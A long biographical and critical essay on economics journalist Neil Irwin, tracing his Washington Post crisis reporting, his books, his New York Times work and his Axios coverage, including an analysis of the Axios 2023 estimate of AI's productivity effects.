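# Neil Irwin: from Washington Post economics reporter to Axios chief economic correspondent

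## The Washington Post, the financial crisis and The Alchemists, 2000 to 2013

Neil Irwin is an American economics journalist who has been chief economic correspondent at Axios, a digital news company, since December 2021. Before that he worked at The Washington Post and The New York Times, where he mostly covered central banks, growth and jobs. AI's effect on the economy has become a main subject of his reporting, and he covers it with the same methods he used for the financial crisis.

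Several terms recur in Irwin's work. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States and sets short-term interest rates. Its two legal goals, stable prices and maximum employment, are known as the dual mandate. They can conflict, since the higher rates that bring down inflation tend to reduce employment. Productivity is output per hour worked, and its growth is the main long-run source of higher incomes. The neutral interest rate is the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Officials can't observe it directly, so they have to estimate it to judge whether their policy is tight or loose.

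### From intern to the Fed beat

Irwin studied at St. Mary's College of Maryland and came to the Post as an intern in 2000. He became a local business writer and a protégé of the columnist Steven Pearlstein, according to a farewell memo by Post editors Greg Schneider and David Cho, reprinted in Andrew Beaujon's *Neil Irwin leaves Washington Post for NYT*. His Financial Sense biography lists his early subjects as the Washington regional economy, economic development and Internet companies.

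Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism, listed Irwin among the ten Knight-Bagehot Fellows for 2006–2007. The fellowship covered tuition and provided a $45,000 stipend for nine months of graduate courses at Columbia University. Irwin holds an MBA from Columbia. The fellowship is partly named after Walter Bagehot, the Victorian editor of The Economist, whose study of money markets, *Lombard Street*, appears in an early chapter of Irwin's first book.

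Irwin began covering the Federal Reserve for the Post in August 2007, just as the market for mortgage-backed securities began to fail, and kept the beat until 2012. The Cato Institute's *Neil Irwin*, a biography from his Axios years, says he led the paper's coverage of the crisis, while an older one on Financial Sense, from his time at the Post, says he "helped lead" it. The older wording is safer, because at least one of the big stories had three bylines.

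### What he reported

Seven months into the job, Irwin was writing about the rescue of Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank. In *Fed Leaders Ponder an Expanded Mission*, a front-page story of March 28, Irwin (2008) cited the Fed's special loan to Bear Stearns on March 14 and its agreement two days later to become an emergency lender to all the major investment firms. For 75 years, the Fed had given direct backing only to traditional banks. Irwin reported that people inside and outside the Fed saw this as "crossing the Rubicon," a step that would draw the central bank deeper into lightly regulated markets.

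The public learned the extent of the Fed's crisis aid only in December 2010, when a new law forced the Fed to release more than 21,000 loan records. Jia Lynn Yang, Irwin and David Hilzenrath examined the records for the Post in *Fed aid in financial crisis went beyond U.S. banks to industry*. The Fed had bought short-term debt from General Electric 12 times, for a total of $16 billion, and from Harley-Davidson 33 times, for a total of $2.3 billion. Citigroup borrowed $18.6 billion on one day in November 2008. The Fed had also lowered its standards and accepted $156 million in collateral from Citigroup that was rated triple-C or worse, the grades most likely to default.

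The article's total of $3.3 trillion may overstate what the Fed had at stake at any one moment, because the reporters added up the peak lending in each program, and those peaks need not have fallen on the same day. In PBS NewsHour's *Fed disclosure sheds light on scope, risk of $3 trillion safety net*, Irwin said that every program had at least broken even, but that taxpayers had carried a lot of risk along the way. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wrote the disclosure rule, complained that the Fed had attached no conditions that might have helped anybody else, such as lending to small businesses or easing the terms of mortgages.

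On January 2, 2010, Irwin published an article about how Americans had fared economically over the previous decade. The economics blog Calculated Risk quoted it under his name in *More Lost Decade* (2010), and The Bend Bulletin ran the syndicated text as *The Lost Decade* (2010). Irwin wrote that the United States had created no net jobs since December 1999, whereas employment had grown by at least 20 percent in every previous decade since the 1940s. Middle-income households made less in 2008 than in 1999 after inflation, and household net worth had also fallen.

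Irwin blamed debt. Household borrowing rose 117 percent between 1999 and its peak in early 2008, and much of the money went into unneeded houses instead of machinery that would have been productive for years. The bust hurt more people than the stock market crash of 2000 because 69 percent of middle-income families owned homes in 2007, more than four times the share that owned stocks.

Irwin himself pointed out an obvious weakness in the comparison, which is that 1999 was close to the top of a boom and 2009 close to the bottom of a severe recession. Almost any series would look bad between those end points. The income figures are harder to dismiss, because they stop in 2008, before the slump had done its full damage. Lawrence Mishel, president of the Economic Policy Institute, a liberal think tank, told Irwin that working-age households had ended the business cycle worse off "in spite of substantial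 growth in productivity." Output per hour can therefore rise for years without the typical household earning more, so a new technology that raises productivity may not make most people richer.

By the end of 2012 Irwin had become economics editor of Wonkblog, the Post's site for policy news and analysis, with a weekday column called Econ Agenda. Explaining the choice in a post that Talking Biz News quoted, Wonkblog's founder, Ezra Klein, said Irwin had covered the Fed and the macroeconomy, interpreted markets and been "the guy who dealt with new, weird economic data."

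### The Alchemists

Penguin Press published *The Alchemists: Three Central Bankers and a World on Fire* in April 2013. Irwin gave his reasons for writing it at a Council on Foreign Relations event that year, *C. Peter McColough Series on International Economics with Neil Irwin*. He said the existing books about 2008 dealt mostly with the United States and Wall Street. He thought the autumn of 2008 was only the start of a panic that spread from subprime mortgages to banks, then to the wider economy and to government debt, crossing the Atlantic more than once. Each time, central bankers were the ones who could respond on a large enough scale, so he followed Fed chair Ben Bernanke, Bank of England governor Mervyn King, and Jean-Claude Trichet, who ran the European Central Bank (ECB) until 2011.

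The first part is largely a history of failure. Sweden's Stockholms Banco, the first central bank, collapsed in the 17th century, and its head, Johan Palmstruch, received a death sentence that the authorities later commuted. The Bank of England had more success in 1866, when it flooded the banking system with money after the London bank Overend, Gurney & Co. failed, and the panic passed fairly quickly. The Fed did not do this after 1929. Irwin described the result in a radio interview on the website of WUWM, a public station in Milwaukee. Banks fail, less money circulates, prices fall, companies cut jobs, and the weaker economy brings down more banks. A central bank can break that loop because it can create money "from thin air," which is the alchemy of the title.

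Bernanke had spent his academic career studying the Depression and Japan's stagnation, and Irwin credits him with moving a step faster than another chairman might have when Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG were about to collapse. But Irwin told the Council on Foreign Relations that any plausible chairman would have responded aggressively, and that the differences lay in "the subtleties." He thought these differences mattered most after the recession ended, when the Fed kept buying bonds to push down long-term interest rates and a more timid chairman might have stopped.

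His evidence for this is mainly a comparison with King. The two men once shared an office suite at MIT and had much the same training, yet the Bank of England was more cautious. But a former Treasury official in the audience suggested that King had the harder task, and Irwin agreed. Investors worldwide want dollars in a crisis, whereas the Bank of England had to worry that too much easing would start a run on the pound. Some of the caution that seems to reflect King's temperament may therefore have come from Britain's position. Irwin's other criticism, that King steamrolled opponents and made enemies of people he needed as allies, is better supported. Alistair Darling, the finance minister he worked with during the crisis, attacked him in a memoir soon after leaving office.

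Trichet gets the most mixed verdict. The excerpt published in The Japan Times as *How three central bankers made today's world in three days* (2013) begins with him and his colleagues on the ECB's Governing Council near Lisbon on May 6, 2010. They were about to sit down to dinner when they learned by phone that the Dow Jones index had dropped about 1,000 points in 15 minutes. The cause turned out to be technical, but the council had dismissed the risks to Europe's financial system that same day, and the crash looked to them like a judgment on their inaction.

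Greece was the worst case. When a country can't pay its debts, its currency normally plunges, which is painful but makes its exports and tourism cheaper. Greece used the euro, so its wages had to fall instead. Trichet pressed Europe's politicians to act but, in Irwin's view, failed to move them before he stepped down on October 31, 2011. His successor, Mario Draghi, lent banks about a trillion euros within six months and promised in the summer of 2012 to do whatever it took to save the euro. The comparison reflects very badly on Trichet, though Draghi also took over when governments were far more frightened.

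Irwin emphasizes the friendships among the central bankers, who met six times a year in Basel, Switzerland, over long discussions and very good wine. His best example is the Fed's swap lines. The Fed lent dollars to other central banks, took their currencies in exchange and reversed the trade 90 days later. Those central banks lent the dollars to their countries' commercial banks, which held dollar assets but could no longer borrow dollars privately. The total peaked at $580 billion in December 2008. Irwin thinks trust made this possible, though he admits that nobody can measure it. The foreign currency that the Fed held until each trade was reversed must also have helped.

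None of the three men had ever won an election. Irwin said it should concern everyone that unelected officials deploy trillions of what are fundamentally taxpayer resources, and he called the Fed "very much a secretive institution" that releases the transcripts of its meetings only after five years. But he knew of no better arrangement. When politicians have had more control over central banks, as in the United States and Italy in the 1970s, the usual result has been inflation. The remaining checks are disclosure and hard questions from legislators and the press. Irwin was more open to changing the Fed's dual mandate. He saw some appeal in a single inflation target, but doubted it would have changed much after 2008, when inflation was too low and unemployment too high, and both called for easier money.

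He was also surprised by how little anger reached the ECB. When Greece needed a caretaker prime minister in November 2011, its leaders summoned their representative at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from Washington, then changed their minds during his flight because any link to the IMF was toxic. They chose Lucas Papademos, a former vice president of the ECB. Matthew Partridge wrote in *Book review*, for the British magazine MoneyWeek, that protesters in Athens and Madrid had burned effigies of the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, many times, while Draghi drew far less attention. Irwin considered the power of central banks settled in most of the world. That may be so, but people may also fail to object to a decision because they don't know who made it.

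### Reviews, a prize shortlist and a new job

The reviews were mostly good. David Warsh, in a 2013 review of *The Alchemists*, disliked the metaphor in the title but thought the international story added something lasting to what others had written. The New York Times review, *When the Global Economy Was on the Brink* (2013), called the book "accessible, engrossing" and praised the breadth of its interviews. It also called the book "squarely centrist" and said it gave little room to critics on either side, whether conservative bankers who feared for the central banks' independence or Paul Krugman, who thought Bernanke had done too little. In September, the Financial Times and Goldman Sachs put the book on the six-book shortlist for their Business Book of the Year Award. Goldman Sachs' *2013 shortlist for business book award* (2013) credits Irwin with reporting from 27 cities in 11 countries.

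The harshest review was Law & Liberty's *Lords of Chaos*, which complained that Bear Stearns gets two pages and the investment bank Lehman Brothers about six, with no new revelations about either. That partly faults Irwin for not writing a different book, since he had set out to tell what came after. The review's objection to his judgment on Lehman is stronger. Irwin lists the reasons against a rescue in September 2008 (no buyer, deep insolvency, too little collateral for an ordinary emergency loan) but still concludes that the Fed "failed the global community of central bankers." He needed to explain what the Fed could lawfully have done, and according to the review he doesn't.

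Irwin has also made a nearly opposite argument, that if officials had saved Lehman, another firm would soon have neared collapse amid demands to let it fail. *Assessing Bernanke*, an Equitable Growth blog post, disputes this by asking why officials took over AIG two days later if Lehman's failure did no harm. But Irwin seems to be arguing that some large failure was coming, which could be true even if that failure was a disaster.

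CEPR (2013), a Washington think tank, made a more basic challenge after the Post ran part of the book under a headline about three days that saved the world financial system. It argued that if the system had collapsed, central banks could have taken over the failed banks and restarted them. Its example was Argentina, which defaulted in December 2001 and had made up the lost ground by the summer of 2003. On this view, Irwin's heroes saved bankers and did little for the rest of society. The argument is a useful corrective to the headline, but it relies heavily on one country. Argentina recovered while the rest of the world was growing, and its own growth stalled when the world economy shrank in 2009. If Europe and the United States had collapsed together, they would not have had that foreign demand to help them recover.

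The National Interest's *The Priesthood of Central Bankers* argues that the three men picked winners and losers by choosing whom to rescue, and that such choices had once needed democratic assent. Irwin mostly defends the outcome. "A catastrophe averted is no small thing," he writes near the end, and he counts a Europe still united and the absence of war among the great powers as part of the achievement. His defense of how central bankers used their power is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who should have that power.

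Irwin left the Post after 13 years to join a digital venture that David Leonhardt, a former Washington bureau chief of The New York Times, was starting at the Times. The venture became The Upshot in 2014. Schneider and Cho announced Irwin's departure to the newsroom in the memo that Beaujon printed. They called him "master of the Federal Reserve beat" and joked that he had been about 12 when he started and that his high-level market theory had done strangely little for the office fantasy football league.

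## The New York Times and a second book, 2014 to 2021

The Upshot opened on April 22, 2014, and The New York Times (2014) named Irwin among its first five reporters. The paper needed a replacement for Nate Silver, whose statistical election forecasts had drawn huge audiences before he left for ESPN. Leonhardt wanted to do more than forecast, and in a staff memo that Talking Biz News printed, he said the goal was to demystify politics, economics and health care in a conversational style, with graphics and interactive tools. In Nieman Lab's *Q&A* (2014), he said he thought Times reporters knew a lot that never reached readers, and asked whether the site could rescue some of it from "the cutting room floor." Early projects covered whether to rent or buy a home and how the American middle class compared with those of other countries. Hillary Clinton cited the middle-class project more than once,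 according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Upshot* (2014).

Irwin became a senior economics correspondent. In a 2018 Mercatus Center podcast interview, *Economic Journalism, Recession Economics, and International Monetary Policies*, he told the economist David Beckworth how he worked. He had thought about becoming an economist until he realized he wasn't good enough at math. He described The Upshot as a small unit of five or six writers, plus graphics editors, that shared some traits with Wonkblog. He said blogs had changed how he wrote. He found his articles from 10 or 12 years earlier "wishy washy," full of phrases such as "this seems to suggest," and said reporters who had studied a subject in depth now had more license to say what they knew.

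Some of what Irwin knew came from meetings with senior Fed officials on "deep background." He could use these conversations to inform his own account, but he couldn't name the officials or even attribute a remark to "a Fed official." Irwin admitted that journalistic purists dislike this system. It also fits awkwardly with the more confident style, because readers get a firm judgment in the reporter's own voice without knowing who helped form it.

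### Two articles and their evidence

In the fall of 2018, ten years after Lehman Brothers failed, Irwin returned to the subject of *The Alchemists* in a Times article, *The Policymakers Saved the Financial System. And America Never Forgave Them.* He argued that the officials who ran the American response got the economics "mostly correct," and certainly more so than most of their critics. To support this, he reviewed the critics' predictions. Some on the right had said that the bank bailout would lead to federal control of the banking system, and that the Fed's bond purchases would cause hyperinflation and end the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency. None of this happened. Investors hated Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner's rescue plan, but other countries later copied its stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe downturn.

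This is a fair way to judge the critics, but it doesn't show that the officials did enough. Irwin conceded to Beckworth that monetary policy was too tight in 2008 and 2009, and that the Fed's second round of bond buying, $600 billion in 2010, should have been more aggressive. If the public argument was over whether to set policy at a four or a seven, he said, Bernanke got it to a two or three, and the right setting may have been one or even minus three. This largely supports the critics who wanted more stimulus. Irwin also thought the rescue had fed populism on both left and right. People could see the bailouts and the rising stock market, and telling them they might otherwise have lost their jobs didn't help.

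The 2017 article *To Understand Rising Inequality, Consider the Janitors at Two Top Companies, Then and Now* compared Gail Evans, a janitor at Eastman Kodak in the 1980s, with Marta Ramos, who cleaned at Apple. According to Commoncog's *How to Win in a Winner-Take-All World*, Evans used Kodak's training programs and rose to chief technology officer over about a decade. Ramos worked for an outside cleaning company and had no such opportunities. Apple keeps design and engineering in-house because they give it an advantage over competitors, and contracts out cleaning because it doesn't. A janitor who works for a contractor therefore loses the chance to move up inside the company she cleans for. Evans must have been a rare case even at Kodak, so the comparison shows how outsourcing can widen inequality but not how much of the increase it caused.

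Irwin used the same story in his second book to argue that contract work can be a good choice for people with scarce skills. An agent for programmers told him that a startup might compare a freelancer at $200 an hour with an employee at $200,000 a year, or about $100 an hour. The employee looks cheaper, but the startup may spend eight months trying to hire one without success. The article was about people hurt by outsourcing, while the book mostly advises people with enough bargaining power to benefit from it.

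### How to Win in a Winner-Take-All World

St. Martin's Press published the book in June 2019. In *The most desired people in the job market?*, a video for Big Think, Irwin explained that he spent his days writing about the economy and his evenings talking with friends about how hard it was to plan a career. He came to think that these were "two sides of the same coin," because a person who understood why some companies were pulling ahead could prepare for the jobs they would offer.

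Irwin's clearest explanation of why big companies pull ahead is in *How to Get Ahead in a Winner Take All World* (2019), an essay for The Atlantic that Government Executive republished. A software company may spend millions of dollars writing a program, but each additional copy costs almost nothing. The more customers the company has, the less each one has to contribute to the original cost, and the more it can spend on improving the product. Irwin thinks this now applies to businesses that don't look like software companies. People choose a bank partly for its mobile app, and Walmart's supply chain depends as much on information as on trucks.

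Hotels are his main example. The five largest lodging companies controlled 43 percent of American hotel rooms in 1997 and 52 percent in 2017. Guests want an app that works, a clean room in a city they don't know, and loyalty points they can spend elsewhere. A chain can hire good developers once and spread the cost across thousands of properties, which an independent hotel can't do. The chains mostly manage hotels rather than own them, and ownership is still widely dispersed. Irwin's best evidence is that the owners keep paying the chains' high fees even though they could go independent.

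That is good evidence that the chains are worth the money to the owners. It is weaker evidence about the effects on guests, who might pay more as competition shrinks, or on hotel workers with fewer employers to choose from. Irwin accepts that concentration can depress wages and discourage innovation, but he calls the underlying shifts "mostly desirable" and expects that tougher antitrust policy would leave a slightly larger number of very big companies rather than an economy of small local ones. But the book's own list of causes, as Commoncog summarizes it, includes not only technology but also two things Congress and regulators could have decided differently: regulations that protect established firms, and the government's tolerance of mergers such as Delta's purchase of Northwest and Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

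Large companies employ many kinds of specialists who struggle to understand one another, and Irwin calls the people who connect them "glue people." He first heard the term from someone at Weta Digital, a visual effects company in New Zealand that is the book's main example. For *Rise of the Planet of the Apes*, Weta's artists had to groom the fur of hundreds of computer-generated apes. They used a program called Barbershop, which later won an Academy Award. Marco Revelant, a 3D artist with no background in software engineering, was ultimately responsible for it. Weta's head of software engineering told Irwin that Revelant didn't look at the code. But Revelant understood the logic of how simulated hair moves, so he could explain what the artists needed in terms the programmers could use, which few other artists could do.

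When Irwin looked up the term "glue people", he found that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had been using it for years as a complaint. Schmidt thought Google had once hired too many of them, and that they sat between departments and slowed everything down. Irwin uses an idea from economics to separate the useful glue people from the bureaucrats. An economy is Pareto-optimal when nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. He calls a worker Pareto-optimal when she can't get better at one relevant skill without getting worse at another. An engineer who could learn a lot about marketing without harming her engineering isn't yet Pareto-optimal. No single mix of skills is best, since an engineering specialist who knows a little marketing and a team leader who is fairly good at both can each be Pareto-optimal.

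The definition is neat but hard to apply. Even a mediocre employee who studies hard might qualify, because time spent learning marketing can't be spent learning engineering. In *A winning effort*, a mostly favorable review in strategy+business, Mark Gimein raised a related problem. He wrote that managers with no particular skills often believe they have many, though everyone else in the office may know otherwise. Gimein also pointed out that becoming very good at one thing is a sound strategy, and that Google often seems to hire that way.

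Some data support Irwin's argument. Burning Glass Technologies, a company that collected online job listings, found that ads for engineering managers offered $95,000 a year on average, and $120,000 if they also asked for experience in strategic planning. Part of that gap may reflect more senior jobs. Stronger evidence comes from religious schools and camps, which in 2014 began taking much longer to hire directors of religious life, although plenty of devout people wanted the work. The delay arose because employers wanted someone who could also run social media and database marketing. Irwin advises workers to read the job ads of the most innovative companies in their field, even if they work for a slower one, and to move sideways for experience when a promotion isn't available.

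Commoncog gave the book three stars out of five. Its reviewer liked the idea of glue people but thought the chapters barely connected, and complained that Irwin tells readers to find a good manager without saying how to recognize one. On the review site StoryGraph, a reader named nghia objected that most of the interviews are with people who became chief executives. This is a serious weakness in a career guide. Many people who never reached the top must also have changed jobs, learned a second specialty and taken risks, and interviews with successful people can't show how often those choices fail.

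The focus on giant companies bothered others. One writer refused to endorse the book because she thought people should fight the winner-take-all economy, not learn to game it. In a 2019 Reddit Q&A, someone asked whether working at a company like Google was the only hope. Irwin replied that such firms would always employ a minuscule share of workers, but that their ways of working would spread, much as Ford's and General Electric's had spread to smaller manufacturers a century earlier. His prediction is plausible for office work but offers little to someone in Marta Ramos's position.

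### What he said about automation

The last part of the book's advice is about software that replaces workers, and Irwin gives people two options. One is to specialize in work that requires improvising in changing conditions, which by his reasoning makes a gardener safer than an accounting clerk. The other is to help with the automation, which he doesn't think requires becoming a programmer. His example is Jarlath Mellett, a fashion designer who still drew with pencil and paper while working with programmers and materials engineers at the clothing company Ministry of Supply.

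On Reddit, he applied the same advice to AI. He expected AI to affect more and more professionals in service industries as it improved, much as robots had contributed to falling manufacturing employment over the previous 20 years. He wrote that radiologists were "very vulnerable" but emergency room doctors were not. He suggested that a lawyer who reviewed contracts all day should learn some programming and help developers build AI to do that work. But in CBS News' *How to keep your job in an increasingly automated world*, he said people should fear automation "a little bit," and that the important thing was to be the person driving the change.

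Irwin was right to expect AI to reach well-paid office work, at a time when many people still associated automation with factories. His advice on how to respond is weaker. Helping to build the software may work very well for the first lawyers who try it but be of little use to later ones, because one contract-reviewing program can serve thousands of law firms and might replace far more lawyers than it takes to build. His other option, work that requires improvising, depends on machines remaining bad at it, and that could change within a career.

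### Productivity and the 1990s

At the Times, Irwin also kept returning to the more hopeful question of when technology would make the whole economy grow faster. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in The New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for years, yet output per hour grew by only about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995. At the start of the 1990s almost everyone expected slow growth to continue. Then productivity growth rose to nearly 3 percent a year for about a decade. Output per hour takes about 47 years to double at the slower rate and about 23 at the faster one.

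The usual explanation for the delay is that a computer is not much use until a company reorganizes around it. A retailer that puts computers in its stores gains little if it still orders and ships goods in the old way. It has to connect the stores to its warehouses and suppliers, retrain people and drop the old procedures. For several years it bears the costs without much benefit. Weak productivity growth therefore doesn't prove that a technology has failed, but it isn't proof of a coming boom either, since productivity has also grown slowly during other periods of significant technological progress.

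After about 2005, productivity growth fell back to roughly its old rate, despite smartphones and cloud computing. One explanation is that new ideas have become harder to find. Conversable Economist's *The US Productivity Slowdown After 2005* (2021) cites research showing that the number of American researchers had increased 23-fold since 1930, but progress had not sped up to match. The post also notes that the economy still seems full of innovations, and that the puzzle is why they don't appear in the statistics. Solow had made the same point about earlier computers.

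In July 2017, Irwin questioned the standard account in *Maybe We've Been Thinking About the Productivity Slump All Wrong*, which he discussed that month in a radio interview with Marketplace (2017). The next year he asked about the historical parallel directly in *Is This a Mid-1990s Moment for the Economy?* For the parallel to hold, productivity had to accelerate and stay high for years, because a strong economy alone wasn't enough.

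The job market of 2018 was a lot like that of the late 1990s, with unemployment below 4 percent, but productivity growth improved only modestly. By July 2019 the expansion was the longest on record, and Marketplace's *This economic expansion's longer than the one in the 1990s* (2019) reported that growth was slower than in the 1990s and that the rich were taking more of the gains. The pandemic ended the expansion in 2020, so nobody can know whether productivity would have surged later.

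Irwin tried again in March 2021 with *17 Reasons to Let the Economic Optimism Begin*. In a passage quoted in The Week's *Will the U.S. economy power a global recovery?*, he wrote that after "two decades of overwhelming inequality and underwhelming growth," there were reasons to think things would get better. Some concerned the next few months. Vaccines were arriving, Congress had passed more relief, and during the pandemic Americans had saved an extra $1.8 trillion that they could now spend. Companies would have good reason to hire and invest. Radio Free's *An 18th Reason to be Optimistic About the Economy* (2021) replied that he had overlooked remote work, which more than 20 percent of workers were doing at least part of the time. Its benefits are easy to miss in productivity figures because the commuting time it saves was never counted as work.

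By June he was more cautious. The two latest relief packages, worth $1.9 trillion and $900 billion, had sent out most of their money quickly, so their fading would reduce growth in the following quarters. Political Wire's *Front-Loaded Stimulus May Lead to Bumpy Year* (2021) quotes him as warning that there was "no modern precedent" for such swings, and that affluent households might not spend their savings.

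The short-term optimism was largely right. The economy grew by about 6 percent in 2021, the most since 1984, and unemployment fell from about 6 percent in March to below 4 percent in December. But in June he had raised the danger of too little spending, and instead spending outran the available supply of goods and workers. Inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022. The recovery still proved sturdier than most forecasters expected. In EconoFact's *Performance, Perceptions and Prospects for the U.S. Economy* (2024), the journalist Binyamin Appelbaum recalled that a year earlier most economists had predicted at least a mild recession. Consumer sentiment had just made its biggest improvement in three decades, though people were still unhappy about prices.

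The longer-term hope is harder to judge. Output per hour fell in 2022 and then began to grow faster, but economists disagree about why. J.W. Mason, whose work Irwin had covered at the Times, gives most of the credit to full employment. In *At Barron's*, he objects to treating productivity growth as the result of unpredictable breakthroughs. When workers are scarce, employers have more reason to adopt existing technologies, and people can leave low-value jobs for better ones without any new technology. The 1990s can't settle the matter, because the United States then had both maturing computer systems and a very tight job market. Mason also warns that short-term movements in productivity often turn out to be noise. If he is right about the cause, the hiring boom that Irwin predicted in 2021 may have done more for productivity than any particular invention.

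## Axios and his first articles on generative AI, 2021 to 2025

Irwin left the Times for Axios at the end of 2021. Ahmed (2021), in *Axios hires Irwin as chief economics correspondent*, reported on December 6 that he would cover the American and global economies, markets and policy. He had no newsletter of his own at first, but was to contribute to several existing Axios newsletters, including AM, PM, Markets, Closer and Capital, and to Pro, a forthcoming premium service for professionals.

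Axios wanted a regular place for Irwin's analysis, its editor-in-chief said in Digiday's *A Q&A with Axios’ Sara Kehaulani Goo on bundling newsletters*, so it created Axios Macro, a weekday newsletter on the economy. Axios (2022) introduced it to readers as the work of Irwin and Courtenay Brown. It began on June 13, 2022, and went out around lunchtime, between the Markets newsletter in the morning and the Closer newsletter after trading ended. The Economic Strategy Group's biography of Irwin calls him the lead author, but Brown has shared the writing from the start. The two usually write as "we," so Irwin's own view is clear only where the text names him.

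### Short pieces with labels

The S&P 500 fell nearly 4 percent on launch day. In the next day's edition, Axios (2022) said the bond market mattered more and used a timeline to explain why. On Friday, new figures had put inflation at 8.6 percent, and a survey had shown that consumers expected higher inflation in the long run. On Monday, a New York Fed survey also looked bad. That afternoon, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Fed might raise rates by 0.75 percentage points that week instead of the half point it had signaled. Irwin and Brown concluded that Fed officials now feared entrenched inflation and would risk upsetting markets to stop it.

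The whole edition was 636 words long. Like other Axios articles, it consisted of short points under labels such as "Why it matters," "By the numbers" and "The bottom line." The format works well for a sequence of events, and it suits Irwin, who had told Beckworth that he disliked his own old hedging. But it leaves little room for reasoning. In the Times, Irwin could follow two janitors at length and develop the comparison between them. An Axios article usually has room for a number but not for an explanation of where it came from, and it may include an objection under "Yes, but" without indicating how much that objection should change the conclusion.

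### The 2023 calculation

Axios published *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* in July 2023, about eight months after generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or analysis on request) came into wide use. Its central calculation assumes that AI makes all cognitive work (work with words, numbers and ideas) 30 percent more productive, and that this work is 60 percent of all labor. Multiplying the two gives an 18 percent rise in productivity across the economy.

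Compounded over ten years, that adds about 1.7 percentage points of growth a year (1.0167 to the tenth power is about 1.18). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress, already expected productivity to grow by 1.5 percent a year. With the added growth, output per hour would be about 37 percent higher after a decade, instead of 16 percent.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) had published the same calculation two months earlier in *Machines of mind*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Axios cited the paper for a different point and gave no source for the 30 and 60 percent. The three economists had offered those figures only as an illustration and allowed "a decade or two" for the gain. Over twenty years, an 18 percent gain adds only about 0.8 points a year.

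The 30 percent figure is the shakiest input. The best workplace evidence at the time was a study of customer support workers, whose output per hour rose by 14 percent when they had an AI assistant. Other early studies found that people could do some programming and writing tasks about twice as fast, while Korinek put the gain for economists at 10 to 20 percent. But 30 percent has to be the average for everybody who does cognitive work, including people who rarely use AI. If the average were 14 percent, the economy would gain 8.4 percent, or about 0.8 points a year over ten years.

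The 60 percent means slightly different things in the two versions. Baily and colleagues meant 60 percent of the value the economy produces, as measured by what employers pay for cognitive tasks. Axios wrote 60 percent of all labor, which is less, because part of that value goes to the owners of buildings, machines and software. If labor's share is 55 percent, for example, cognitive work accounts for a third of the total and the immediate gain is only about 10 percent. In standard growth models, the gain then gradually approaches the Axios version's total of 18 percent, but only after companies respond to more productive workers by investing a lot more.

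Multiplying a sector's gain by its size is a common shortcut known as Hulten's theorem. The result depends almost entirely on the inputs. The Richmond Fed's *Aggregate Effects of the Adoption of AI* compares the Brookings paper with two other studies, one by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he applied the same theorem but assumed that AI would affect less than 5 percent of the economy within ten years, and he got a total gain of under 0.7 percent in a broader measure of productivity that counts capital as well as labor. His inputs reflected what AI could do at the time, and the models have improved quickly since, but nobody had good evidence for the high inputs either.

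Baily and colleagues also expected scientists and managers who work faster to innovate faster, and thought this effect would matter more in the end. The Axios calculation left it out, and in that respect was more modest than its source. In their example, productivity growth rises from 2 to 2.4 percent a year. The change would be hard to notice in a single year, but after a decade the economy would be about 4 percent larger than otherwise (they put it at 5). Their most optimistic projection adds a full percentage point of growth from innovation to the 18 percent, and output nearly doubles in 20 years.

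### Higher rates and lower inflation

Axios also expected higher real interest rates (rates minus inflation), based on reasoning from Michael Feroli, chief U.S. economist at JPMorgan. If people who expected their incomes to grow by 2 percent a year now expect 4 percent, they will want to spend some of the extra money today. But they can only buy what the economy produces today, so interest rates have to rise until enough of them decide to wait. The neutral interest rate would therefore go up, and the Fed would unintentionally stimulate the economy if it left its own rate unchanged.

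The case for lower inflation is that companies have less room to raise prices when they can suddenly produce more and demand changes slowly. Axios gave three precedents: the productivity surge of the late 1990s, the growth of trade with China in the 2000s and the shale gas boom of the 2010s.

The two arguments don't fit together easily. In Feroli's argument, households increase their spending quickly, before AI has delivered the extra goods, which would push inflation up. Both forecasts could still come true if the productivity gains arrived early, or if interest rates rose soon enough to hold spending back.

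### When would it show up?

Irwin took up the question of when AI might raise productivity in January 2024, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. In the Macro edition with his takeaways, Axios (2024) asked whether the coming year would be more like 1987, when Solow couldn't find computers in the productivity statistics, or 1995, when the boom was about to start. Brynjolfsson, one of the Brookings economists, had told Axios in 2023 that it was closer to 1995, because AI needed less supporting investment than earlier computers had. In Davos he was still "very bullish." The other optimists Irwin quoted were the U.S. head of KPMG and the head of Salesforce's AI business, whose companies both sold AI services.

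Irwin thought companies would need time to adapt to AI, as they had with earlier computers, because they would have to retrain their staff and check the software for security and accuracy. He expected AI to bring significant change in 2024, but wasn't sure the statistics would show it.

The next month, in *New York Fed chief John Williams on rate cuts*, Irwin and Brown (2024) asked Williams whether the strong productivity growth of 2023 was real and would last. He thought much of it was a rebound from the pandemic. Measured from late 2019, productivity was on about the same trend as in the decade before. He agreed with their suggestion that he wasn't counting on "the AI narrative."

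Williams had two reasons. Productivity had grown by 1 to 1.5 percent a year for decades, and sustaining that growth had always required something new. Computers had once been the source, and AI might simply be the next one. He also noted that between 1995 and 2005 the United States had made many of the world's computers and chips, so it gained from producing the new technology as well as from using it. By 2024 it made only a small share of them. He didn't rule out a decade or more of faster growth, but thought it was too early to know.

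His first reason is a serious problem for the 2023 calculation, in which Axios added 1.7 points to a forecast of 1.5 percent. If some of that 1.5 percent already depends on AI being the next useful technology, Axios counted part of the benefit twice.

Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, was more hopeful. Axios' *Why AI could boost the economy faster than past technologies* reported her remarks from a March 1 panel on AI and the labor market at the U.S. Monetary Policy Forum (San Francisco Fed, 2024). New technologies usually take over dull tasks first, then help people with the rest of their work, and eventually create new kinds of jobs. Daly thought AI might be doing all three at once. Economists often draw the gains from a technology as an S-shaped curve, small at first, then steep, then flat. She thought the curve for AI could be shorter and steeper.

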